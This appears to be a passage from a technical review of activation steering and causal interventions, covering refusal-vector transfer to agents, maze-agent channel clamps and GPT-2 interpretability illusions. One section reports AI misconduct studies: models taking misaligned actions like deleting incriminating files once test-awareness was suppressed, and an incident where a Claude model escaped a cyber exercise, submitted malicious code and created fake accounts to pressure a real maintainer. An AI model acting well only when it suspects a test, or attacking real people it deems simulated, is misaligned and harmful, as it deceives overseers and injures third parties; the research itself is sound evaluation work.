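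For the two emotions, editing about half the tokens by this rule produced 89 to 92% of the change from a constant edit. In a separate test on Gemma, also editing half the tokens, toxicity fell by 0.12 when every token was equally likely to be edited, by 0.21 when the probability depended only on the current shortfall, and by 0.24 with the full rule. The last two results are about one standard deviation apart, so most of the benefit came from looking at the current token.

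The choice of tokens also affected quality. The table shows the perplexity of Gemma's replies to ordinary instructions while the researchers steered it away from toxic text. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict, and a large rise usually means less natural writing.

| Tokens edited | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 23.0 |
| Half, by the rule with a running average | 23.9 |
| Half, the least aligned | 24.5 |
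| Half, at random | 30.2 |
| All | 41.2 |

Eshraghi and colleagues attribute these differences entirely to the choice of tokens, but the size of the edits probably differed too. They kept each edited activation's component along the steering vector between 0 and 40, and subtracted 35 from it to reduce toxicity in Gemma. Ignoring a further step that rescales the activation, a component of 40 would fall by 35, to 5, while a component of 10 would fall by only 10, to 0. A rule that picks the most toxic activations therefore makes larger changes per edit than a random rule with the same budget. Reporting the total change to the activations alongside the number of edited tokens would show how much of the advantage comes from timing.

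### A constant edit over twenty turns

Agents usually run for longer than a single reply, so the effects of a constant edit have more time to build up. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-8B through conversations of 20 turns, with replies of up to 300 tokens, and kept the cache throughout. The edits were meant to bring a concept, such as islands or mathematical operations, into every reply. They ran 30 conversations for each method, and another language model judged whether each reply contained the concept and was fluent.

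The table compares the average over the first three turns with the average over the last three. The standard vector is the difference in average activations. The filtered vector, which the paper introduces, leaves out directions in which other concepts vary more than the target does.

| Method | On-concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2% → 2% | 100% → 100% | 2% → 2% |
| Instruction in the system prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
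| Constant edit, standard vector | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| Constant edit, filtered vector | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |

With the standard vector, the share of replies that were both fluent and on-concept fell from 36% to 10% because the model began repeating itself. It still mentioned the concept about as often at the end as at the beginning.

A constant edit does not necessarily make the model lose fluency. The model remained mostly fluent with the filtered vector, which used the same code and schedule. The researchers chose each method's strength from its performance on the first turn alone, and the standard vector had already made a third of the early replies less than fluent. A weaker edit with the standard vector might have kept the model fluent for longer.

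Xenos and colleagues describe the standard method as degrading "under persistent KV caching", but they did not test it without a persistent cache. The earlier text can also keep repetition going, because a model that reads several repetitive replies is likely to write another. To distinguish these causes, a researcher could start each turn by re-encoding all earlier turns without the edit, then apply the edit only while the model generates the new reply. If the model stayed fluent, the edited cache probably caused the original degradation. If it still became repetitive, the earlier text or the edit to the current reply would be enough to explain the failure.

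### From chat to tool use

Researchers mostly tune steering vectors in chat, where an edit lasts for one reply, and may then use them in agents that run for many turns. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, tested whether the same steering strength has the same effect in both settings. The vectors made a model either more or less likely to refuse requests. In the agent setting, the model received the same request in a format that alternated reasoning with tool calls, using dummy tools that returned fixed results.

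In an earlier paper, Pinto summarised each model by a gain, the effect of the edit in the agent divided by its effect in chat. A gain above 1 suggested that the agent setting amplified the edit. The later paper measures the effect at many strengths and finds that the gain depends on which strength the researcher picks. The gain ranged from 0.07 to 1.11 for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 10.05 to 0.84 for Qwen2.5-7B with the edit that increases refusals. In all five cases where the comparison was possible, the agent setting seemed to amplify the edit at one strength and weaken it at another.

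An invented例 shows why a single ratio can mislead. Suppose an edit of strength x has the effect x²/(x² + m²), where m is the strength that produces half of the full effect, and suppose m is 10 in chat and 5 in the agent. The gain, which is the agent's effect divided by the chat effect, is then 3.6 at strength 2, 2.5 at strength 5 and 1.2 at strength 20. The agent always needs half the strength to produce the same effect, but someone who tested only strong edits would conclude that the setting hardly matters.

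Pinto therefore compares the strengths that produce half the effect. The units differ between models, so only the last column can be compared across rows.

| Model and edit | Chat | Agent | Agent ÷ chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, more refusals | 4.84 | 5.85 | 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, more refusals | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 |
| OLMo-2-7B, fewer refusals | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, more refusals | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 |
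| Gemma-3-12B, more refusals | 2,320 | 1,434 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fewer refusals | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.36 |

In four of the six cases, the agent clearly needed less strength than the chat model. At high strengths, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both had gains close to 1 (1.00 and 1.04), although one needed more strength in the agent than in the chat model and the other needed less.

The agent's prompt was three to five times as long as the chat prompt, and the agent ran for several turns, so a constant edit covered many more tokens. This might explain why most models needed weaker edits in the agent than in chat. Llama-3.1-8B was the exception, but the 95% interval for its shift included zero when Pinto left out strengths above the range where the measurements were reliable. The chat prompt also contained an instruction to comply that the agent's prompt lacked.

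Very strong edits also complicated the comparison between the agent and the chat model. In OLMo-2-7B, the edit for more refusals raised the measured effect in the agent to nearly its maximum at strength 30, but the effect fell to zero at strength 43 because the output had become incoherent. The agent appeared to need much more strength than the chat model when a curve was fitted through all the points, but less when the comparison used the strength at which the measured effect first reached one half. Pinto excluded this case.

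Pinto's program re-encodes the entire transcript at every turn with the edit on, so each turn reads keys and values computed from edited activations. The paper presents re-encoding as ruling out problems caused by reusing an old cache, but its appendix acknowledges that, with the same edit at every turn, a correctly maintained cache would have given equivalent results. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of the edited cache, the text the agent has written and the edit to the current turn. Re-encoding the earlier turns without the edit would isolate the edited cache's contribution.

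In some newer models, the key-value cache is only part of the carried state. One example is Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, which combines attention with recurrent layers called Gated DeltaNet. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) steered five traits of an agent using this model, including its autonomy, in a study of 1,800 rollouts. An edit can fade from the state of the recurrent layers, as it can in an LSTM, while the attention layers still hold the keys and values of the edited tokens. Re-encoding a transcript removes the edit's internal effects only if the software rebuilds the recurrent state as well as the cache.

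Yap concludes that the five steering vectors act mainly on one axis of agency rather than on five separate traits. An edit meant to change one trait may therefore change how readily the agent acts in general, and a constant edit would apply that broader change at every turn.

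## Constant internal edits compared with lasting changes to the environment

Researchers can also test what an agent responds to by making a lasting change to its environment instead of editing its activations. Mini and colleagues tried both methods, clamping activations to indicate cheese on a chosen square and also placing real cheese there. If the two tests agree, that alone does not show that the clamped activations are what steers the agent. If the clamp has less effect than the real cheese, that alone does not show that the edit missed some of the relevant activations.

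### What each test holds fixed

Suppose a researcher moves the cheese from square A to square B before the rollout starts. Every image the agent receives then shows the cheese at B. All the activations that depend on the cheese change to match, and an agent with memory builds a record that agrees with what it sees. The move also changes the game, because the agent now has to reach B to get the reward and end the run.

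If the researcher leaves the cheese at A and clamps one channel to indicate B, the images still show cheese at A. The network computes its other activations from those images, so each new observation conflicts with the clamp. The agent gets no reward for reaching B, and doing so doesn't end the run.

| | Cheese moved to B | Channel clamped to indicate B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | Unchanged | Unchanged |
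| Images | Cheese at B | Cheese at A |
| The channel itself | Follows the image | Stays where the researcher set it |
| Other channels in the same layer | Agree with B | Agree with A |
| Memory, if the agent has one | Agrees with B | Mixes traces of A and B |
| Reward and end of the run | At B | At A |

Moving the cheese shows how the whole agent behaves in a different situation, but not which activations cause the change in behavior. Clamping a channel shows the effect of that channel alone, while the rest of the network still responds to the cheese's original position.

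An edit that replaces enough of the network's activations has the same effect as moving the cheese, at least on the next action. In the maze network, the later layers receive all their input through the 128 channels of the layer that Mini and colleagues edited. If a researcher replaces all 128 with the values the network would compute with the cheese at a new location, the action probabilities are exactly those for real cheese at that location. The researcher has to compute new values at every step, because the old ones also encode the agent's earlier position.

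### When the two tests agree

Suppose clamping the channel and moving the cheese each send the agent to B in 90% of rollouts. A researcher would need several assumptions to conclude that the clamp has the same effect as moving the cheese, and that the channel therefore drives the agent's choice of destination.

Comparing the clamp with moving the cheese by success rate alone assumes that equal rates mean equal effects. If both tests used the same 100 mazes, the clamp could have failed in ten of them and moving the cheese in ten others. Comparing action probabilities square by square is a stricter test.

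Treating a constant clamp as equivalent to moving an object assumes that the two continue to match as the agent moves. Another network might encode the cheese's direction from the agent instead of its position in the maze. Clamping such an activation at "left" would at first have the same effect as moving the cheese to the agent's left. Once the agent had walked left past the cheese, however, the cheese would be on its right and the clamp would still indicate left. The maze network's cheese channels are laid out like the maze, so a constant clamp reasonably imitates a stationary object.

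The weakest assumption is that moving the cheese normally redirects the agent through this channel. The clamp shows that the channel *can* redirect the agent. To test whether the network relies on it, the researcher must also move the cheese while holding the channel at the values it would have had with the cheese at A. The invented figures below show the share of rollouts that go to B.

| | Channel indicates A | Channel indicates B |
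|---|---|---|
| Cheese at A | 5% | 90% |
| Cheese at B | 85% | 95% |

The agent goes to B in 85% of rollouts even when the cheese has moved and the channel still indicates A, so other channels can redirect it almost as well as this one. This would not be visible from comparing only the clamp (90%) with the ordinary move (95%), which agree closely. It could happen if B lies on a route the agent favours anyway, so that either signal is enough. If the figure had been 10% instead of 85%, nearly all of the cheese's influence would have passed through the channel.

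Finally, the argument depends on the researcher having named the variable correctly. Déletang and colleagues show how easily a researcher could misname it. They trained an agent in T-mazes where the floor, either grass or sand, always indicated which end held a reward pill. There the agent almost always reached the pill. When the researchers moved the pill independently of the floor, the agent went to a pill on the left 53.6% of the time and to one on the right 47.3% of the time, about chance. When they changed the floor independently of the pill, in about 99% of rollouts the agent went to the end that the floor had indicated during training. A second agent, trained on all four combinations of floor and pill, followed the pill and ignored the floor.

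A researcher might find a channel in the first agent that distinguishes "pill on the left" from "pill on the right" in its training mazes. Clamping that channel might reproduce the agent's usual behaviour perfectly, but the label could still be wrong, because the channel might indicate the floor instead. Only changing the environment to separate the pill from the floor can correct the label.

### When the edit is weaker

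In the maze experiment, real cheese attracted the agent more strongly than the clamps did. Mini and colleagues attributed this difference to cheese-seeking circuits they had not identified, but there are at least three other possible explanations.

A run ends when the agent reaches real cheese, but continues when it reaches the location targeted by a clamp. This can't explain the gap in the experiment, because what happens on arrival doesn't affect the path score. It could matter a great deal in a study that counts final positions. Suppose the agent reaches B in 80% of rollouts under both tests. With real cheese, all of those runs finish at B. With the clamp, the agent may leave B, and if only half of those runs have it there at the time limit, the count falls to 40%. Counting first arrivals in both tests would remove this false difference.

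Fresh observations may also work against the edit. The mazes contained no cheese when Mini and colleagues scored the clamp, so the images showed an empty square at the target and no rival location. In a network without memory, the sight of that empty square can influence the action only through activations that the clamp leaves alone. If those activations respond to whether there is cheese at the target and affect where the agent goes, they are the kind of circuit that the researchers said they had missed. An agent with memory could also accumulate evidence against the edit over many steps.

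The most serious alternative explanation is that the edits imitate the natural activations poorly. The researchers tuned the strength of both edits, choosing +5.5 for the single channel by hand on one maze, so the edits were probably not much too weak overall. But the best value may vary with the target. Real cheese also produces a whole pattern of activations in each channel, while the clamp changes only one value. Each channel has 16 by 16 values for a game board of 25 by 25 squares, so even that one value covers about two and a half squares. The eleven channels might therefore carry all the network's information about the cheese, and a crude edit to them could still have less effect than real cheese.

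To separate these explanations, a researcher could place real cheese at each target in turn, run the network on the same maze, copy the values of the eleven channels, and insert them into the run without cheese, repeating this for every square along the path. If the score rose to that for real cheese, the eleven channels would be sufficient and the hand-made clamp would explain the shortfall. If it stayed lower, the remaining influence would have to come through the other 117 channels, because copying all 128 reproduces the effect of real cheese exactly.

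Mini and colleagues inserted natural values in their replacement test, but the values came from mazes with different walls, and the researchers did not compare the result with moving the cheese in the original maze. Their conclusion is plausible, especially since they picked the eleven channels by eye and could easily have missed others, but the gap alone doesn't establish it.

### A belief about the cheese or a motivation to seek it

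The team's earlier, informal account of this work described channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese. One reader asked why the channel wasn't simply the agent's belief about where the cheese is, since that belief should change when someone moves the cheese.

The team replied that several channels encode the cheese's location, and that each seems to start a slightly different computation that leads the agent towards the cheese under slightly different conditions. They used "cheese-seeking motivation" to mean roughly any part of the network's computation that draws the agent to a place, which is the cheese's location whenever there is cheese. On this definition, a channel that encodes the location is part of the motivation.

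The reader accepted that motivation must ultimately consist of simple operations, but doubted that editing beliefs would reliably control a more capable agent, which might turn the same belief into many different plans. The team agreed.

The definition settles what to call the channel, but it leaves open what the channel does. A simple model makes the question precise. Let the agent's attraction to a square x be

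attraction(x) = w × b(x) + g(x)

Suppose the agent's attraction to square x is w·b(x) + g(x), where b(x) is how strongly the network registers cheese at x, w is how much cheese attracts the agent, and g(x) is any direct attraction to the square. If w is 2, raising b by 3 at the target adds 6 to its attraction, and so does raising g by 6. The first edit changes a belief and the second changes a motivation, but the agent moves the same way at every square under both. Keeping either edit on for 300 steps only repeats the same result.

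How long the agent pursues the target therefore doesn't help identify a motivation. Under a constant clamp, the pursuit persists because the researcher maintains the clamp. We would learn more about the network if the pursuit continued after release, but a lasting false belief could also explain that. In the dark-room experiment described earlier, a false memory of the key's location affected the agent's searches long after the researchers had installed it.

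Even if an edited agent moves as it would if the cheese had been moved, this doesn't show whether the edit changed b or g. A belief is the more natural reading because moving the cheese changes b, but an edit to g of the right size would produce the same movements.

A situation in which w changes would help. For example, an agent could learn to approach cheese in mazes with blue walls and avoid it in mazes with red walls, making w positive in blue mazes and negative in red ones. If a channel registers where the cheese is, clamping it to B should make the agent approach B in blue mazes and avoid it in red ones, but if the channel makes B attractive in itself, the agent should approach B in both. A single decision in each kind of maze might be enough to distinguish the two. The maze network only learned to approach cheese, so it would need further training before anyone could run this test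 on it.

### A brief push that separates memory from position

Moving an object changes everything that depends on it at once, so it is a realistic test but sometimes a poor way to locate the cause. In the T-maze experiment by Déletang and colleagues, introduced in the second section, a patch of grass or sand indicates which end of the maze holds the reward. The experiment shows why a brief change can be more informative.

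The causal model has three variables. F is the floor patch at the start, P is the half of the corridor the agent is in partway along, and T is the end it finally reaches. An arrow runs from F to P, because the agent walks along a different wall depending on the patch, and another runs from P to T. If the agent remembers the patch internally, there should also be an arrow directly from F to T. If it stores the information only in its position, F should make no further difference to T once P is known.

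Watching the agents can't show whether they use F or P at the junction, because the two almost never disagree. After grass, both the agent with LSTM memory and the agent with none walk on the left and finish on the left, and after sand they do the reverse. To make F and P disagree, the researchers pushed the agent towards the opposite wall after three steps in a random half of the rollouts, then let it move freely.

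| Probability | Agent with memory | Agent without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Walks on the left after grass | 0.984 | 0.991 |
| Walks on the right after sand | 0.996 | 0.985 |
| Ends on the left after grass, no push | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| Ends on the right after sand, no push | 0.996 | 0.977 |
| Ends on the left after grass, pushed to the right | 0.996 | 0.107 |
| Ends on the right after sand, pushed to the left | 0.996 | 0.004 |

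The push made no measurable difference to the agent with memory. The researchers' estimate in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the rollouts, so even a perfect record gives a figure slightly below 1. With 250 successes and no failures, the estimate would be 251/252, or 0.996, so this agent may never have gone to the wrong end after a push.

The other agent's figure of 0.107 is harder to explain. If the half of the corridor the agent is in were all that determined where it went, an agent on the right after grass should behave like one on the right after sand, which finishes on the left at most about 2% of the time. The pushed agent finished there nearly 11% of the time. It has no memory, so the cue must have left some other trace in the environment. P records only which half the agent is in, so it would not show whether the push had left the agent on squares it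 would rarely reach by itself, which may be what happened.

A lasting change to the cue would not have distinguished the two agents. If the researchers had replaced grass with sand before the start, memory and position would have changed together, and both agents would have walked along the other wall and finished at the other end. If the researchers had changed the patch after the agent had passed it, neither agent could have seen the change.

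The push works because it changes the agent's position but not its memory. Ending the push is just as important. If the researchers had kept pushing into the wrong arm of the maze, both agents would have finished there, whatever they remembered. Once the push stops, an agent with memory can return to its side of the corridor.

### Hiding a test from a language model

Researchers face a similar choice when they test the conduct of language-model agents. They often put a model in an invented situation where misconduct would be easy, but the model may behave better if it internally represents the situation as a possible test. To measure this effect, researchers can suppress that representation or change the scenario.

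Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes the internal method. The researchers chose 14 vectors that might represent awareness of a test. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". Each of the other four was the difference between the activations for two contrasting prompts, such as one describing the model as undergoing testing and one describing it as having a conversation. The edit was constant because the researchers steered the model away from these vectors at every token position.

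In 100 invented scenarios, the unedited model mentioned that it might be in a test more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the vectors made it mention testing less often. Suppressing some of them also led it to take misaligned actions, such as deleting incriminating files, in at most 8 to 9% of scenarios, and for most vectors in 5% or fewer. Suppressing ten random features reduced mentions of testing by less and never led to misaligned actions. The random features matched the ten chosen features in strength, but not the four prompt differences, whose sizes varied.

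The edit raised misaligned actions from none to a few percent in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but they stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. In longer conversations with an automated auditor, the researchers had to weaken the edit to keep the model coherent, but some vectors still increased concerning behaviour more than random vectors did. The edited model mostly went along with harmful instructions and didn't pursue harmful aims of its own.

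Anthropic could not rule out that the vectors also contained something related to ethical behaviour. The edit may also have impaired the model's reasoning. In one example, the edited model deleted the files without the deliberation that normally comes before misconduct in these scenarios. When Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.5 with somewhat different vectors and tests, misconduct increased only slightly. In the automated audits, random features produced part of the same increase.

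The clearest example of changing the scenario followed a real incident. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and gave it access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. In its reasoning, the model described the people it was attacking as simulated.

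If that belief explained the attack, evidence that the maintainer was real should have prevented it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the run from just before the model submitted the code, using simulated tool results. By that point, a summary had replaced the long transcript in the model's input. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the evaluation and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task. The additions stayed in the model's input, so this was a lasting change to its environment.

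When asked, the model with about four additions said more than half the time that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. It still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples.

The effect of that last section rules out the simplest explanation, that the model paid no attention to the summary, but two others remain. The model may not have believed the additions while it was working. It sometimes still reasoned that the maintainer was simulated, and the direct questions show only what it concluded when someone asked. The measure may also have been too coarse to show a partial effect. If the additions had cut the chance of an attack at each turn from 50% to 10%, a model with 50 turns would still have attacked at least once in 99.5% of runs.

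Järviniemi and colleagues changed only the text, but an internal edit could help test whether the model attacks because it believes nobody would suffer. Researchers could suppress the model's representation of the target as simulated while it works, and check with a probe that the representation has weakened. If the attacks continued, that explanation would be harder to defend.

Borrowing the vectors from the Sonnet 4.5 experiment would be a mistake, because "this is a test" can mean either that someone is checking the model's conduct, which is a reason to behave well, or that the target isn't real, which is an excuse to attack it. Suppressing a vector that mixed the two ideas might raise or lower the attack rate, and either result would be hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues measured the two ideas separately in a wider set of 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious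 code to an outside target in 60% of samples, and it considered that its alignment might be under evaluation in only 2%.

Later Claude models behaved much better in those scenarios, with rates of 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. But they also suspected an alignment test far more often, so the researchers could not tell whether the models had improved or had merely recognised the situation. Suppressing that suspicion throughout the same scenarios would be a useful next step. If attacks returned, but not when random vectors of the same strength were used instead, the models had probably behaved better because they suspected a test. If attacks did not return, improvement would be the more likely explanation, provided the edit had removed the suspicion.

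A model may notice either kind of intervention, since a rewritten scenario can look artificial and an internal edit may be detectable. *Steering Awareness* (2025) reports that specially trained models detected up to 95.5% of steering vectors for concepts not included in that training, with no false alarms on unedited runs. The training did not help them resist the edits. A model with this ability could infer that it was being tested from an edit meant to hide the test.

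The two kinds of test are most useful as a pair, and the right pair depends on the question.

| Question | Internal edit | Environment change | What the results would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the cheese influence the agent through this channel? | Give the channel the values it has when the cheese is at B | Move the cheese to B, with the channel free and then held at its values for A | If both redirect the agent, but the move fails when the channel is held, the cheese acts mainly through this channel. If the move still works, other channels carry the location too. |
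| Why is a clamp weaker than real cheese? | Copy natural values into the known cheese channels | Put real cheese at the target | Equal effects mean that the clamp was a poor imitation. A remaining gap means that other channels contribute. |
| Does the channel encode a belief or an attraction? | Clamp it to B where the agent seeks cheese and where it avoids cheese | Put cheese at B in both settings | Agreement in both settings favours a belief. If the clamp attracts the agent even where it avoids cheese, the channel makes B attractive in itself. |
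| Does the agent remember a cue internally? | Swap its memory partway along the corridor | Push it to the opposite wall, then let go | If only the swap redirects it, it relies on memory. If only the push does, it relies on position. |
| Does suspicion of a test improve a model's conduct? | Suppress that suspicion at every token, with random vectors as a control | Make the scenario more realistic | If both increase misconduct, suspicion was probably restraining it. If only the edit does, the vectors may have other effects, or the new scenario may not have convinced the model. |
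| Does a model attack because it thinks the target is simulated? | Suppress the representation of a simulated target while it works | Add evidence that the target is real | If both reduce attacks, the belief matters. If only the edit does, the model probably didn't believe the evidence. If neither does, the attack may not depend on the belief, or the measure may be too blunt. |

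## Other explanations for the effect of a lasting edit

If a researcher clamps an activation for 300 steps and the agent walks to a new square, the clamp can evidently cause that behaviour, but possibly through a pathway in the network that ordinary activations never use. The result therefore doesn't show what normally drives the policy. Stronger and longer edits are more likely to force the behaviour this way.

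An edit that has no effect is just as hard to interpret. If a researcher switches off one component for one step and the agent behaves as before, the component may be irrelevant, other components may have made up for the loss within that step, or the network may have recomputed the missing information at the next step.

### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a toy network in which an edit produces exactly the right output by the wrong route. The network takes a number x, computes three hidden values and combines them:

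h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The signal passes through h₃. The value h₁ varies with the input but does not affect the output, so it is disconnected. The value h₂ would affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant.

Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher wants the network to behave as if the input were 5. Setting h₃ to 5 works, and so does replacing the component along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ with its value from a run on input 5. The two runs differ along that direction only because h₁ differs, but the replacement changes h₁ and h₂ equally. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

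Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, a language model. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". They replaced activations in one layer with those from the same sentence with the names in the opposite order. They also trained a single direction in that layer to have as much effect as possible.

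| Activations replaced | Reduction in the model's preference for the right name |
|---|---|
| The whole layer | −8% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |

Replacing the whole layer slightly strengthened the preference, even though the layer contains the learned direction. Most of the direction's effect also depended on a part of it that the next weights cancel out. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

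Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion" and think such directions reflect how networks spread information over many activations. They also consider the evidence weak, because the edit changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that counting changed answers is too strict a measure, since several components usually contribute to an answer and three with an effect this size would together reliably change it.

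Wu and colleagues also object that the check for a disconnected part would reject h₃, the route the toy network is supposed to use. When they removed the disconnected part of h₃, only 20% of its effect remained, but that figure depends on leaving the remaining vector shortened. The vector restores the full output of 5 if it is rescaled to unit length. The remainder of the misleading direction does the same, so the check doesn't distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the toy network's labels are artificial, because rotating the coordinates of its hidden layer would swap them. In GPT-2, the same relabelling would have to mix activations from different components, so there they can appeal to what each component normally does.

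A more general check is to replace the whole state at the same place. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that, for changes small enough to treat as linear, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. So a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. By this approximation, the rest of the GPT-2 layer contributes about −55 percentage points. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's tests on other tasks, most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the effect of a natural change rather than to maximise its own effect.

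A larger effect from editing one direction than from editing the whole state doesn't prove that the edit acts through an unnatural route. Makelov and colleagues found a second direction, elsewhere in GPT-2, that they consider faithful to the model's normal computation. It scored 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole state at that point. This comparison shows how much of an effect's size to distrust, but it doesn't identify the route that produced the effect.

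In the maze network, the equivalent reference is replacing all 128 channels, which has the same effect as moving the cheese. The clamps had a weaker effect than real cheese, so they show no excess effect, but even a weak effect can come through an abnormal pathway within the network.

### Activations outside the normal range

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that an ordinary steering vector can easily activate an unused route. Its example network classifies inputs as A or B and has two natural inputs of each kind. When the average difference between the classes was added to each B input, the network classified both as A, with scores of 0.25 and 0.5, the same as the natural A inputs. But one of the two scores came entirely from a unit that none of the four natural inputs activates, which could not be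 discovered from the output.

The first control is to record activations during ordinary rollouts and check whether each edited value falls within the recorded range. Researchers should also measure how far the whole edited pattern lies from the nearest recorded ones, because values that are normal individually can form an unusual combination. Suppose the natural values of two activations fill a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but combining their nonzero coordinates gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Replacing a few channels and leaving the others alone can create this kind of combination.

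Even when a steering vector connects two natural activation patterns, the activations between them can be unnatural. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares two ways of moving a language model's activations between concepts such as days of the week. A straight path left the curved surface on which natural activations lie. A path along that surface gave outputs closer to those of the unedited model.

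An unusual activation is harmless to some conclusions, because if the unusual part doesn't affect later layers, it can't explain the behaviour. But an edit may look harmless in one situation and not in another. In an extended version of their example, Grant and colleagues add a signal from the context. When the signal is below 0.75, the edited network still answers A. Between 0.75 and 1, it switches to a third class, although a signal of that size would not cause the switch without the edit. A constant edit acts in many more situations than a one-time edit, so researchers should check it on states from the whole rollout.

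The second control is to vary the strength of the edit. An effect that appears at strengths found in ordinary rollouts is less likely to depend on an abnormal route than one that appears only at strengths far beyond those. Most of the single-channel clamps that worked in the Heist study needed strengths far beyond the ordinary range.

However, a strong edit may also be necessary because the next layer partly reverses it. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) report that in five of seven families of language models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. When they amplified one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. They suggest that this may be why some steering requires up to ten times a feature's highest natural value, though they did not test this. If they are right, an edit that looks extreme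 where the researcher applies it could be of ordinary size one layer later. Recording the range in the following layers as well would show whether it is.

### General disruption

A large enough disturbance can change behaviour regardless of what it represents, so the usual control is an edit of equal size in a random direction. Matching the size takes care. Activations grow or shrink from layer to layer, so Xenos and colleagues set the strength of each edit as a fraction of the current activation's length. A clamp changes its activation by a different amount at every step, so a fair control would calculate at each step how far the clamp would have moved the activation and move it that far in a random direction.

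Outperforming random directions is also a fairly weak test, because many of a network's thousands of directions may hardly affect its output. A better control is a vector computed from the same examples with shuffled labels, because it is built from differences between real activations. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares steering vectors for language models with both kinds of control, and with a third that matches the edit's side effects on the output. The steering vectors clearly did better than all three.

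The same study limited how much each edit could reduce scores on chosen capability tests, but edits within those limits could still damage abilities that the tests did not cover. A useful check is therefore to test the agent on tasks that the edit should not affect. For example, an agent clamped to seek a new square should still avoid walls, take short routes and, in a game with keys, open locks.

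Disruption is an unlikely explanation if the agent goes to a square that the researcher chose in advance, as it was for the robots that settled on the donor's tray. It is even less likely if the agent's destination changes each time the researcher moves the clamp.

### Writing to memory, and adding to it repeatedly

Sometimes the procedure for making an edit changes behaviour by itself. The software may round numbers differently, reset a counter or fail to restore part of the state. Researchers can test for this by writing an identical copy of the memory back into the agent, using the same code and schedule as the real edit. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses a similar control for a constant edit to a language model. It ran the model with the steering strength set to zero, which revealed any difference between its set-up and the one that had produced the original answers.

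To test whether the agent reacts to any change in memory, the researcher needs to substitute different content with the same meaning, not an identical copy. The robot study did this by swapping records of the same colour.

Repeated additions can also build up in a carried state. The second section described a memory that keeps nine-tenths of its value at each step, so adding 1 every step brings it close to 10. If the agent changes course after seven steps, a researcher could repeat the experiment with the memory clamped at 1, and then at 10. If only the clamp at 10 works, and works immediately, the agent was responding to the size of the value rather than to how long the edit lasted.

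A clamp prevents accumulation only where the researcher applies it. Suppose a second memory also keeps nine-tenths of its value at each step and adds the first one's value. With the first clamped at 1, the second still rises towards 10. The researcher therefore also has to record the rest of the carried state and check whether it leaves its normal range as the rollout continues.

### Repair within a step

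*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) removed one attention layer at a time from a language model with seven billion parameters, replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts. It then measured the score of the word the model had ranked most likely before the removal. After some removals, a later attention layer contributed more to that score, and other late layers that normally lower it lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these changes made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. A component that matters a great deal in normal operation can therefore seem unimportant when researchers remove it.

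*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found such self-repair in several model families. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, though it sometimes more than made up for the loss.

Researchers can control for repair by editing the backup components too. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) returns to GPT-2 Small and the task about Mary and John. Removing the three attention heads that mainly supply the right name reduces its lead of 2.57 over the wrong one by only 0.28. Removing eight known backup heads as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects.

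Their method for finding backups measures how much more each head matters after the main three are removed. It ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. When they instead removed sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so general damage doesn't explain the result.

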